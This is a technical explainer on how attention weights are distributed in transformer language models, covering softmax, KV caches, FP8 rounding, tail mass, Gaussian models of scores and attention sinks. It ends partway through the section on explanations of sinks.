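# Small attention weights in transformers: how attention is distributed and whether near-zero weights matter

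## What is an attention weight, and why is it almost never exactly zero?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which combines information from different places in a text. The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it computes a share for every token it may use there. These shares, called attention weights, add up to 1. A few are usually large, and in a long text thousands are close to zero. Whether the near-zero weights contribute anything matters in practice as well as in theory, because a computer fetches as much data for a token with a negligible weight as for one with a large weight.

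### How a model writes one token at a time

Given a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors had 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and have thousands in many current models. They pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector in two steps, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*), so an earlier word can affect the prediction of a later one only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at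 the final position into probabilities for the next token.

### Scores, softmax and the weighted sum

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Tarasov and colleagues describe the query as representing the position that needs context, the key as a label for each token, and the value as the content the head can pass on.

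To compute its output at one position, the head takes the query q from that position and compares it with the key kⱼ of each visible token j. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, gives the score, which many papers call a logit:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so without the division the scores would have a standard deviation of 8. They suspected that scores this large push softmax, the next step, into a region where it passes on almost no training signal.

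Softmax turns the n scores into weights by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds everything up:

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Suppose that a head has four visible tokens, with scores 5, 2, 0 and 0. The four exponentials add up to 157.8.

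| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.940 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.047 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The output is then 94% of A's value vector, plus small amounts of the other three. A score of 0 is not special, and C and D still get a weight. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the weights, because only the differences between scores matter. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this property shift invariance in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*. The gap of 3 between A and B makes A's weight about 20 times B's, and the gap of 5 between A and C makes it about 148 times C's.

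A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Without token A, token C's score would stay the same, but its weight would rise to about 0.11. So a small weight means that a token scored low relative to the others in the same text, and isn't a fixed measure of how well the token matched the query.

### Heads, layers and the KV cache

Vaswani and colleagues used eight attention heads in each attention layer of their model, each with its own matrices and so its own weights over the same tokens. They used several because a single head has to average everything into one result. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one more matrix. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the same calculation as a sum over heads and tokens, in which each term is a value vector already transformed by this last matrix, with the attention weight as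 its coefficient.

The sum has many terms in a current model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Google models that mix local attention layers, which cover only recent tokens, with global layers, which cover the whole text. According to Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, the version with 31 billion parameters has 50 local layers, which cover the last 1,024 tokens, and 10 global layers, with 32 heads per layer. With 32,768 tokens of text, the model computes about 12 million attention weights for every token it generates. Each head in a global layer divides a total of 1 among 32,768 tokens, an average of 0.00003 per token. Whatever the model has learned, at most 1,000 of those tokens can have a weight of 0.001 or more, so more than 31,000 must have smaller weights.

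When a model generates a token, it uses only the newest query but the keys and values of all the visible tokens. It stores the keys and values from earlier steps in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Every new token adds a key and a value, so under standard attention the cache grows with the text. Its size in bytes is 2 × layers × texts processed at once × tokens × stored key-value heads per layer × entries per key × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for keys and values. For the Gemma model, whose local layers keep only recent tokens, Bainsla measured a cache of 3.29 GiB for one request of 32,768 tokens.

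Designers have reduced this figure by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, a technique that *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces through several generations of models. Sharing shrinks the cache but doesn't change the number of attention weights, because each head still has its own query and scores every visible token. Tarasov and colleagues note that reading in the prompt, which the model can do for all tokens at once, is usually limited by arithmetic, while generating tokens one by one is usually limited by memory speed, because each step reads the whole cache but does little calculation. Engineers would therefore like to skip the tokens with small weights.

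### Self-attention and cross-attention

The models described so far use self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. Most current language models are decoder-only. They have a single stack of layers that continues a text, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, say in English, and a decoder, which wrote the German translation. The encoder used self-attention in both directions, since the whole source sentence was available from the start. Each decoder layer used self-attention over the German words already written and also cross-attention, in which the queries came from the decoder and the keys and values came from the encoder. The decoder therefore produces two sets of weights for each word it writes, one over the source sentence and one over the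 translation so far, and each set adds up to 1 within every head. Weights from the two kinds of attention are not directly comparable, because a cross-attention weight is a share among the few dozen tokens of a source sentence, while a self-attention weight in a long document may be a share among tens of thousands.

### Which weights are exactly zero

A token that the head may not use gets a weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues mask later tokens in the decoder's self-attention by setting their scores to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights 0 because the exponential of minus infinity is 0. Some implementations use a very large negative number instead. The code in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) uses −1,000,000,000, whose exponential is positive but so small that the computer stores it as 0. Masks of this kind depend on a token's position,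 not its content.

Mathematically, a head that uses softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) cites this as the motivation for research on softmax replacements that allow exact zeros. *AdaSplash-2* (2026), part of that research, calls softmax attention dense for the same reason.

However, computers store numbers with limited precision, and very small weights can round to zero. This hardly ever happens in the 16-bit format BF16, whose range is so wide that a score would have to be nearly 90 below the largest one. It matters a great deal in 8-bit arithmetic, which some recent software uses for speed. *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (Lau, 2026) explains that in the common 8-bit format E4M3, the smallest positive number is 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, and anything below 2⁻¹⁰ becomes 0. The software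 rounds each token's exponential, taken relative to the largest one, before the final division. A token's weight therefore becomes zero when its score is more than 6.93 below the highest score, which means that its weight would otherwise be less than about a thousandth of the largest weight. Tokens C and D in the example, whose scores are 5 below the highest, would keep nonzero weights, but the format would round their relative value from 0.0067 to 0.0059.

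Lau simulated what this rounding does to a head with 4,096 visible tokens. Four of them were attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights but add little content. The scores of the rest followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the sinks scored 7 above the average, 82% of the non-sink tokens rounded to zero. All the non-sink tokens together held 52% of the attention mass, which is the sum of the weights on a set of tokens. Lau multiplies the two figures to estimate that rounding removes 42% of the total mass. That is too high, because the tokens that round to zero have the smallest weights. Under the same normal distribution, they hold only about half of the non-sink mass, so the loss is closer to a quarter of the total. This is still a large loss, given that each of their weights was under a thousandth of the largest. When the sinks scored 12 above the average,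 almost all the non-sink tokens rounded to zero, but the loss was below 1%.

The usual remedy is to multiply the numbers by a constant before rounding and divide by it afterwards. With a factor of 256, none of the tokens in Lau's case with a gap of 7 rounded to zero. Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, examined one layer of Mistral-7B on a text of about 16,000 tokens, dividing the visible tokens into blocks of 64. In 91% of cases, even the largest weight in a block was less than about 1/256 of the largest weight for that position, and in 24% it was less than about 1/65,000. After they scaled each block separately, the tokens that still rounded to zero held at most 0.8% of the mass at any position. Visible tokens therefore do get zero weights in practice, but these zeros come from the arithmetic, and scaling can keep their combined share very small.

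### The tail and its mass

About the same number of tokens vanish in Lau's two cases, but those tokens held very different amounts of weight. Suppose that a method keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. The other visible tokens form the tail, and their total attention weight is the tail mass, τ. After dropping the tail, the method usually renormalises the kept weights, dividing them by 1 − τ so that they again add up to 1. Tzachristas and colleagues prove that τ is exactly the total variation distance between the old and new weights, which here is the share of the total weight that has moved from one token to another.

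With k = 2 in the example of four tokens, A and B are kept, the tail mass τ is 0.013, and renormalisation raises A's weight only from 0.940 to 0.953. The tail mass can be much larger even when every weight in the tail is small. Suppose a head has 910 visible tokens, of which 10 together hold 0.73 of the mass and the other 900 have a weight of 0.0003 each. Dropping one of the 900 raises every other weight by 0.03%, which is hard to detect. Dropping all of them removes 900 × 0.0003 = 0.27 of the mass, and renormalisation then raises each of the ten kept weights by 37%.

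The weights alone do not show whether this tail is important, because a token's effect on the output also depends on the length and direction of its value vector, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone point out. When a head adds up nine hundred value vectors, they largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, but reinforce one another if they have a common component. A single token with a weight of 0.0003 could in principle affect the output more than other tokens with the same weight if its value vector were unusually long. Whether any single small weight matters is therefore a separate question from whether the small weights matter together.

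## How unevenly are attention weights spread in trained models?

The combined mass of the small weights depends on how unevenly an attention head divides its total of 1. Some researchers studying trained models describe attention as concentrated on a handful of tokens, while others find that it takes hundreds of tokens to account for nearly all of a head's mass. Both descriptions can be true of the same head because the researchers used different measures.

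### What the common measures count

The simplest measure of unevenness is the largest weight a head gives at a position. It does not depend on how the head divides the rest. If the largest weight is 0.6, the other 0.4 could be on one token or spread over ten thousand.

Entropy takes every weight into account:

H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + … + αₙ ln αₙ)

The entropy H of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have equal weights. Dividing H by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and allows comparisons between texts of different lengths. e^H is the number of tokens over which a head would have to spread its weight evenly to have the same entropy. However, very different distributions can have equal entropies.

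Other researchers sort the weights from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 50%, 90% or 95% of the mass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, uses 90% and divides the count by the number of visible tokens to get an "effective span". The count for 95% is the smallest k that keeps the tail mass τ at or below 0.05, so this measure comes closest to showing how many tokens to keep in practice. The count can change greatly with the chosen percentage.

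Another measure is the share of weights below a threshold such as 0.001. In a long text this share is high for any head, and it reaches 100% for a head that divides its attention evenly among 2,000 tokens.

The table compares two invented heads with 1,001 visible tokens each. The single-peak head gives 0.6 to one token and 0.0004 to each of the other 1,000. The 31-token head divides its weight evenly among 31 tokens and gives the remaining 970 practically nothing.

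| Measure | Single-peak head | 31-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tokens holding 50% of the mass | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens holding 95% of the mass | 876 | 30 |
| Weights below 0.001 | 99.9% | 96.9% |

The single-peak head looks far sparser than the 31-token head when measured by largest weight, but keeping 95% of the attention mass takes 876 tokens in the single-peak head and only 30 in the 31-token head. Entropy does not distinguish the two heads at all. Calling a head "sparse" therefore means little without naming the measure.

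### Histograms from BERT and RoBERTa

*On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (Ji, Jain and colleagues, 2021) is an early systematic study of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models are encoders, which attend in both directions. People used them to fill in missing words, classify texts or find answers in a passage, not to write text token by token.

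For each token, Ji and colleagues drew a histogram of the weights it gave to the others, on a logarithmic scale that began at 10⁻⁸. In most heads the histogram resembled a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the weights form a bell curve. The weights in such a head span several powers of ten. In most heads, fewer than ten tokens on average received half of the total weight. In the first layer, however, it took more than ten in seven of the twelve heads. The number of tokens needed fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last two.

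Some heads were much more extreme. In one RoBERTa head, at least 90% of the attention weights were below 10⁻⁸ for 96% of the tokens. Ji and colleagues point out that a weight close to 1 forces the others close to zero. This explains why weights are small, but not why they are this small. If the largest weight were 0.99, the remaining 0.01 split evenly among 500 tokens would still give each one 0.00002. A weight is 10⁻⁸ of the largest one only if its score before softmax is about 18 lower.

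Some of these very small weights may come from padding, the filler tokens that software usually adds to make texts equally long when it processes several at once. A mask gives padding a weight of zero. Ji and colleagues do not mention padding in their paper or its appendix. If they counted it, their share of weights below 10⁻⁸ is too high, and they may also have overestimated how many attention weights a model can lose with little loss of accuracy, which they put at about 80%. The number of tokens that hold half the attention mass is firmer evidence, because masked tokens add nothing to the mass.

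In BERT, half the attention mass usually lies on fewer than ten tokens, but the last few per cent are spread over hundreds. Tzachristas and colleagues also measured the model on texts of 512 tokens and found that a head needed, on average, 124 tokens to reach 95% of the mass and 206 to reach 99%. The 16 largest weights held 74% of the mass on average, but about 20% or less in one case in twenty.

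### Measurements on generative models

Attention could be distributed differently in generative models than in BERT, because their tokens can attend only backwards, every position can attend to the first token, and the texts are often much longer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

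Oskin first separated out the attention sinks, defined broadly as the start-of-text marker, the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any other token that received more than 5% of a passage's total attention weight. This small group received 60% of the weight. Of the remaining weight, a little over half went to the current token and the 64 before it, 18% to content words further back, and 17% to distant function words such as "the" and "of".

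These last two figures together amount to about 14% of the total mass, divided among many hundreds of tokens, for an average weight of around 0.0001. Some of these distant tokens surely have large weights at some positions, since Oskin also found heads that copy from a particular earlier word. But the average is low enough that many of the tokens could be negligible individually and still hold a noticeable share as a group.

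Attention was less concentrated in the much smaller models that Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained for *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*. These generative models had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. The researchers looked for heads whose attention pattern varies so little between texts that a fixed pattern could replace it. The 36 steadiest heads had a mean normalised entropy of 0.837, against 0.678 for other heads in a comparable mix of layers. With 3,000 visible tokens, an entropy of 0.837 is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 810 tokens, and 0.678 to about 230. The steadiest heads gave the first token only 0.023% of their attention, which is less than an equal share, so they do not use it as a sink. The models were trained on only about 2.5 billion tokens, and their attention may not resemble that of a large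 commercial model.

Koley, Singhania and Bhatele (2025), in *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention*, looked at small weights more directly. They ran five generative models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens and recorded, at every step, the weight that exceeded 50%, 75% or 87.5% of a head's weights. (They call these values attention scores, but they took them after softmax.) As the text grew, these values fell roughly along a power law:

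weight at step i ≈ a · i⁻ᵇ

Koley and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each head and text. The median R², the share of the variation in the logarithm that the curve accounts for, was between 0.6 and 0.8, and the worst 5% of fits had an R² of about 0.4 or below. A fit based on only the first 64 steps often predicted the later steps badly, while 512 steps were usually enough for a median near 0.6. This accuracy is good enough for their purpose of predicting a cut-off for small weights without sorting the weights at each step.

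The power law does not describe how unevenly a head divides its attention at any one step. Perfectly even attention would follow such a law exactly, with b = 1, because each of i tokens would have a weight of 1/i. The three recorded values also do not cover the largest weights. At step 4,096, about 512 tokens have weights above the 87.5th percentile, and these tokens may receive most of the attention.

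### Does one token usually take nearly all the weight?

The measurements suggest that in most heads the largest attention weight is usually well below 0.9. Some heads are winner-takes-all, meaning that at most positions a single token has a weight of 0.9 or more. At those positions, the head passes on roughly one token's value vector, and the other weights add up to at most 0.1. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* describes one such head, which gives 0.94 of its weight to the first token.

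Entropy limits how often a single token can have a weight of at least 0.9. If one of 3,000 tokens has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the normalised entropy is 0.14, and a larger top weight makes it lower. The heads that Li and colleagues did not select had an average normalised entropy of 0.678. With that average, at most 37% of positions could have a token with a weight of at least 0.9, even if every other position had the maximum entropy of 1. For the 36 steadiest heads, the limit is 19%. The true figures must be lower because attention is never perfectly even at all the other positions.

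In Mistral-7B, a token that holds at least 90% of the attention mass at a position is most likely a sink. But in the median head, all the sinks together held that much at only 3.8% of positions, so a single sink cannot have done so more often. Single sinks may reach 90% often in a minority of heads, because in a quarter of all heads the sinks together reached it at 22.6% of positions or more. For other tokens, the averages give a looser limit. Whenever a non-sink token has a weight of 0.9, at most 0.1 remains for the sinks. Since sinks hold 60% of all mass, this can happen in no more than about 45% of cases. The actual figure is probably well below that limit, because Oskin also reports that heads spread their mass smoothly over distance.

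These limits are derived from averages, and a direct count of the largest weights in current large models would be better evidence. Still, the limits show that winner-takes-all attention is not the norm in Li and colleagues' models and is unlikely to be the norm in Mistral-7B.

### Differences between heads, layers and positions

Heads differ greatly in how widely they spread their attention, and averages over all heads can hide this. On BERT with 128 tokens, Tzachristas and colleagues counted how many tokens each head needed to reach 99% of its attention weight. The mean over all heads was about 59, but one head in the first layer needed 123 on average, while one in the third layer needed 1.1, meaning that a single token usually held almost all of its weight.

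Attention is often spread most evenly in early layers. *ProxyAttn* (2025) examined a Llama model on texts of 8,000 tokens and found that attention in the first layer was very dense. In the other layers, the 1,024 tokens with the largest weights in one head also held much of the attention mass in the layer's other heads. The heads differed mainly in how strongly they concentrated on these tokens, and less in which tokens they weighted most. In Li and colleagues' models, 21 to 24 of the 36 steady, even heads were also in the first four of the twelve layers.

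However, depth alone does not predict how concentrated attention is. Oskin reports that in Mistral-7B, sinks held 84% of the mass at layer 2 but only 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. Nearby tokens' share of the remaining mass hardly changed with depth, staying at 48–57% in every group of layers.

The same head can also be sharp at one position and diffuse at another. Ji and colleagues found 18 heads in RoBERTa and 2 in BERT where a few tokens, mostly punctuation, function words and special markers, distributed their attention quite differently from the other tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated earlier "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia at that "a", and the later head responds to places that do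 not belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. An average measure of this head's sparsity would therefore depend heavily on the texts used.

### Why roughly Gaussian scores give lognormal weights

The lognormal histograms have a simple explanation. A score is a sum of many products, one for each entry of the query and key, and sums of many terms often have an approximately Gaussian distribution. Taking the logarithm of a token's weight gives

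ln αⱼ = sⱼ − ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The last term is the same for every token at that position, so the logarithms of the weights are the scores shifted by a constant. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the weights are lognormal. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) uses the same property of the exponential function to design a form of attention that needs less computation and has a similar distribution of weights.

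The standard deviation of the scores, σ, then determines how unequal the weights are. With σ = 2, a token that scores one standard deviation above the average has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an average-scoring token, and a token two standard deviations above has about 55 times as much. The mean weight is also 7.4 times the median, and about 84% of the tokens have less than the mean weight. With σ = 4, the mean is nearly 3,000 times the median. A bell curve of scores can therefore produce thousands of near-zero weights without any sharp division between relevant and irrelevant tokens.

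### How many tokens hold 95% of the mass?

Tzachristas and colleagues use this model to derive how many tokens a head must keep. They assume that all n scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and find the smallest k that leaves a tail mass of at most ε. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below x, Φc(x) = 1 − Φ(x) the share above it, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of Φ.

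A token contributes mass in proportion to exp(s). Multiplying the bell curve of scores by exp(s) produces another bell curve, with the same width but centred on μ + σ². With many tokens, the share of the mass that lies above a score t therefore approaches

Φc((t − μ − σ²) / σ)

This share has to equal 1 − ε, which gives the cut-off

t = μ + σ² + σ Φ⁻¹(ε)

The share of tokens with scores above the cut-off is Φc((t − μ)/σ). Substituting t gives the rule:

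k/n ≈ Φc(σ + Φ⁻¹(ε))

For ε = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.645. With σ = 2, the head needs Φc(0.355), or 36%, of the tokens. With σ = 4, it needs Φc(2.355), or about 1%, of them. The same formula gives the other values in the table.

| σ | Tokens for 50% of the mass | Tokens for 95% | Tokens for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

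The row for σ = 2 resembles the measurements on BERT. Half the mass falls on 9 of 400 tokens, but reaching 95% requires 144. The first row corresponds to the idealised queries and keys for which Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. A head with such scores would need three-quarters of the tokens to reach 95%, so training has to spread the scores further apart before a head can reach that share with few tokens.

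The rule holds in the limit of very long texts, and it becomes less accurate as σ grows. Tzachristas and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial Gaussian scores with ε = 0.01. The prediction was within 0.1% of the true number up to about σ = 2.2, but 3% too low at σ = 3. The gap would be wider at σ = 4, where half of the theoretical mass comes from tokens that score more than four standard deviations above the average. Only about one token in 32,000 scores that high, so a text of 10,000 tokens usually contains none. The total mass is then smaller than the theoretical value, and the head needs more than 1% of the tokens to reach 95% of it.

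### How well the Gaussian model fits real scores

The rule roughly describes real attention, but its numbers are unreliable. For BERT with 512 tokens, Tzachristas and colleagues found that heads had to keep 24% of the tokens on average to leave a tail mass of 0.05. The rule gives this figure when σ is about 2.3. With the same σ, it predicts 77% for a tail mass of 0.001, but the measured average was 59%, so no single σ fits both results. Averaging across heads may explain part of the mismatch, since a mixture of very even and very sharp heads would produce a similar pattern even if each head's scores were perfectly Gaussian.

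Tzachristas and colleagues also report that real scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores occur more often than it predicts. Extra tokens with very high scores concentrate the attention weight, so a head can need fewer tokens than the rule suggests. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) uses a Gaussian approximation to predict whether a head relies mainly on nearby tokens, and reports that the approximation is typically off by a factor of about 2 to 5. That may be accurate enough to sort heads into two groups, but it is too rough to set a precise cut-off.

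Li and colleagues instead tracked the score between two fixed positions across 500 texts. A Gaussian curve fitted the scores closely in some heads and poorly in others. When they drew each score independently from its fitted curve, the resulting weights differed more from the real ones than another sample of real weights did. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase and get similar scores.

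Sinks violate the model most clearly. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) compares the scores in a Llama model with a Gaussian distribution, but leaves out the first token as an outlier. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) derive an equivalent form of the same rule as one example of a more general result for scores whose distribution stays the same as the text grows. They note that the result can fail when scores become sharper in longer texts, when the mixture of nearby and distant tokens changes, or when a fixed set of positions always keeps a sizeable share of the attention.

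Sinks are such a fixed set, and their effect on the rule is easy to estimate. Suppose they hold 60% of the mass, as in Mistral-7B, and the scores of all other tokens are Gaussian with σ = 2. A method that keeps the sinks and allows a total tail mass of 0.05 can drop an eighth of the remaining 40% of the mass. Setting ε = 0.125 for the other tokens gives Φc(0.85), so the method has to keep about 20% of them, instead of the 36% needed without sinks. Much of such a head's apparent sparsity comes from the weight on its sinks, and the weights of the other tokens are no more uneven relative to each other than they would be without them.

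## Why does so much weight go to tokens that say little?

Attention sinks receive most of the attention weight in Mistral-7B but add little to the heads' output. The usual explanation starts from softmax, which makes each head's weights sum to 1 at every position, even when no visible token is relevant.

### How a head passes on almost nothing

Many heads are useful only at certain positions. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. At other positions, it gives its weight to the start-of-text marker. The marker has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small elsewhere.

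Softmax weights sum to one, so a head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors. This average is close to zero only if the vectors cancel or if most of the weight falls on tokens with short value vectors. Cancellation would have to work for every text, so it is much simpler to put the weight on a token that is always present and has a short value vector.

Suppose content tokens have value vectors of length 1, the first token has one of length 0.05, and a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95. The first token adds at most 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 to the length of the output, and the other tokens together add at most another 0.05. The output is at most a tenth as long as it would be if the head gave all its weight to a single content token.

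The first token can take most of the weight only if its score is far above the others. To get 0.95 of the weight against 1,000 other tokens that all have the same score, it must score 9.9 higher than they do, and against 100,000 tokens it must score 14.5 higher. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a theory that training keeps pushing the scores apart because softmax never gives the other tokens exactly zero. This might explain some of the weights below 10⁻⁸ that Ji and colleagues found in RoBERTa.

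The first token suits this role in a generative model because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vectors do not depend on the rest of the text. They also stand out from other tokens' vectors, for example in length. Oskin found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the start-of-text marker's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long, while later newlines' vectors had ordinary lengths.

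In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B gets high attention scores even though its keys and values are unusually short vectors. They traced the high scores to direction. A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which more than makes up for its length. When Gu and colleagues fed Mistral and Llama models a single repeated token, the sink disappeared, because all the copies have identical vectors in these models and attention scores can't distinguish the first from the rest.

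### How common are sinks?

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" while trying to run models on very long texts with only the recent tokens in the KV cache. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. Keeping four of them solved the problem. This is probably because softmax makes a head's weights sum to one. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token and that token disappears, every remaining weight becomes five times as large, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds five times as much of the other tokens' value vectors.

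Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL had one, compared with 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. With random tokens instead of normal text, the figures were still between 70% and 91%. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had sinks. Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

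Under Gu and colleagues' threshold, a head that gives the first token an average weight of 0.35 counts as having a sink, although most of its weight goes to other tokens. A high percentage of heads with sinks therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the weight goes to the first token. That percentage also tends to fall as the text gets longer. Su and colleagues cite a figure that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, but the largest of several thousand weights can still be modest.

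First-token sinks are much weaker in at least one family of models. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In 85% of heads, the average weight on the first token was below 0.077. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with shorter prompts, the corresponding figure was 0.265, still below the 0.3 that Gu and colleagues require. OLMo may have sinks elsewhere, since sinks can also form on newlines, full stops and words with little meaning. In BERT they form on the special tokens that mark the start of a text and separate its parts, and in image models they often form on patches of plain background.

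### When sinks appear in training

To find out what produces sinks, Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. Under the standard settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps and then strengthened. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, and they did not form when the training data were too limited. Sinks are therefore learned, not an automatic result of softmax.

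The training data influence where attention sinks form. When researchers replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, 27% of heads had a first-token sink, compared with 18% in the standard model. The token's meaning therefore cannot be the reason for its weight. When they made the first two tokens random, the sink mostly moved to the second. It also moved when they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every training text. Being the earliest visible token is evidently not enough to make a token a sink, because in models whose heads could see only a limited number of recent tokens, the earliest one in view usually did not become one.

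Further experiments changed the attention calculation. Some models had one extra key in every head that was learned in training, belonged to no token, and had a value vector fixed at zero. Others used the sigmoid function, which converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained sigmoid models both with and without normalisation, which divides the weights by their total. The table gives the proportion of heads with a first-token sink and the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text).

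| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key and zero value | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra value only | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 0.4% | 3.70 |

With the extra key, the sink moved to that key, and 73% of heads gave it an average weight above 0.3. Gu and colleagues then replaced its zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length. With the longest vector in one series, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, while 26% used the first token again. This is strong evidence that a sink has to contribute little to the output, because few heads used the extra key as a sink when doing so added a large vector.

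The two sigmoid models differ only in normalisation, which suggests that normalisation is a cause of the sink. (For the model without normalisation, the researchers divided the weights by their total afterwards, only to measure the sink.) The result also held in models with 1 billion parameters, where 45% of heads had a first-token sink under softmax, compared with 2.5% under sigmoid attention without normalisation. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. Models of this size are still small by current standards, so the experiment does not establish that much larger models can do without sinks with so little increase in loss.

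### By-product, key bias or brake on mixing?

Researchers have described sinks as a by-product of normalisation, as a bias in the keys, and as a way to limit how much information mixes between tokens. These accounts are at least partly compatible.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, formalises the normalisation account using an artificial task. Each sequence contains a start marker and one trigger token. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Ran-Milo proves that a single softmax layer can make the error very small only if, with high probability, it gives nearly all its weight to the marker at every position except the trigger.

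The proof uses a conflict between the two parts of the task. If a content token had a sizeable weight at a position where the output must be zero, its value vector would have to be close to zero. But the average computed at the trigger depends on that value vector. The marker is not part of the average, so only its value vector can be zero without causing errors. ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zero weights and does not force the weights to sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the marker.

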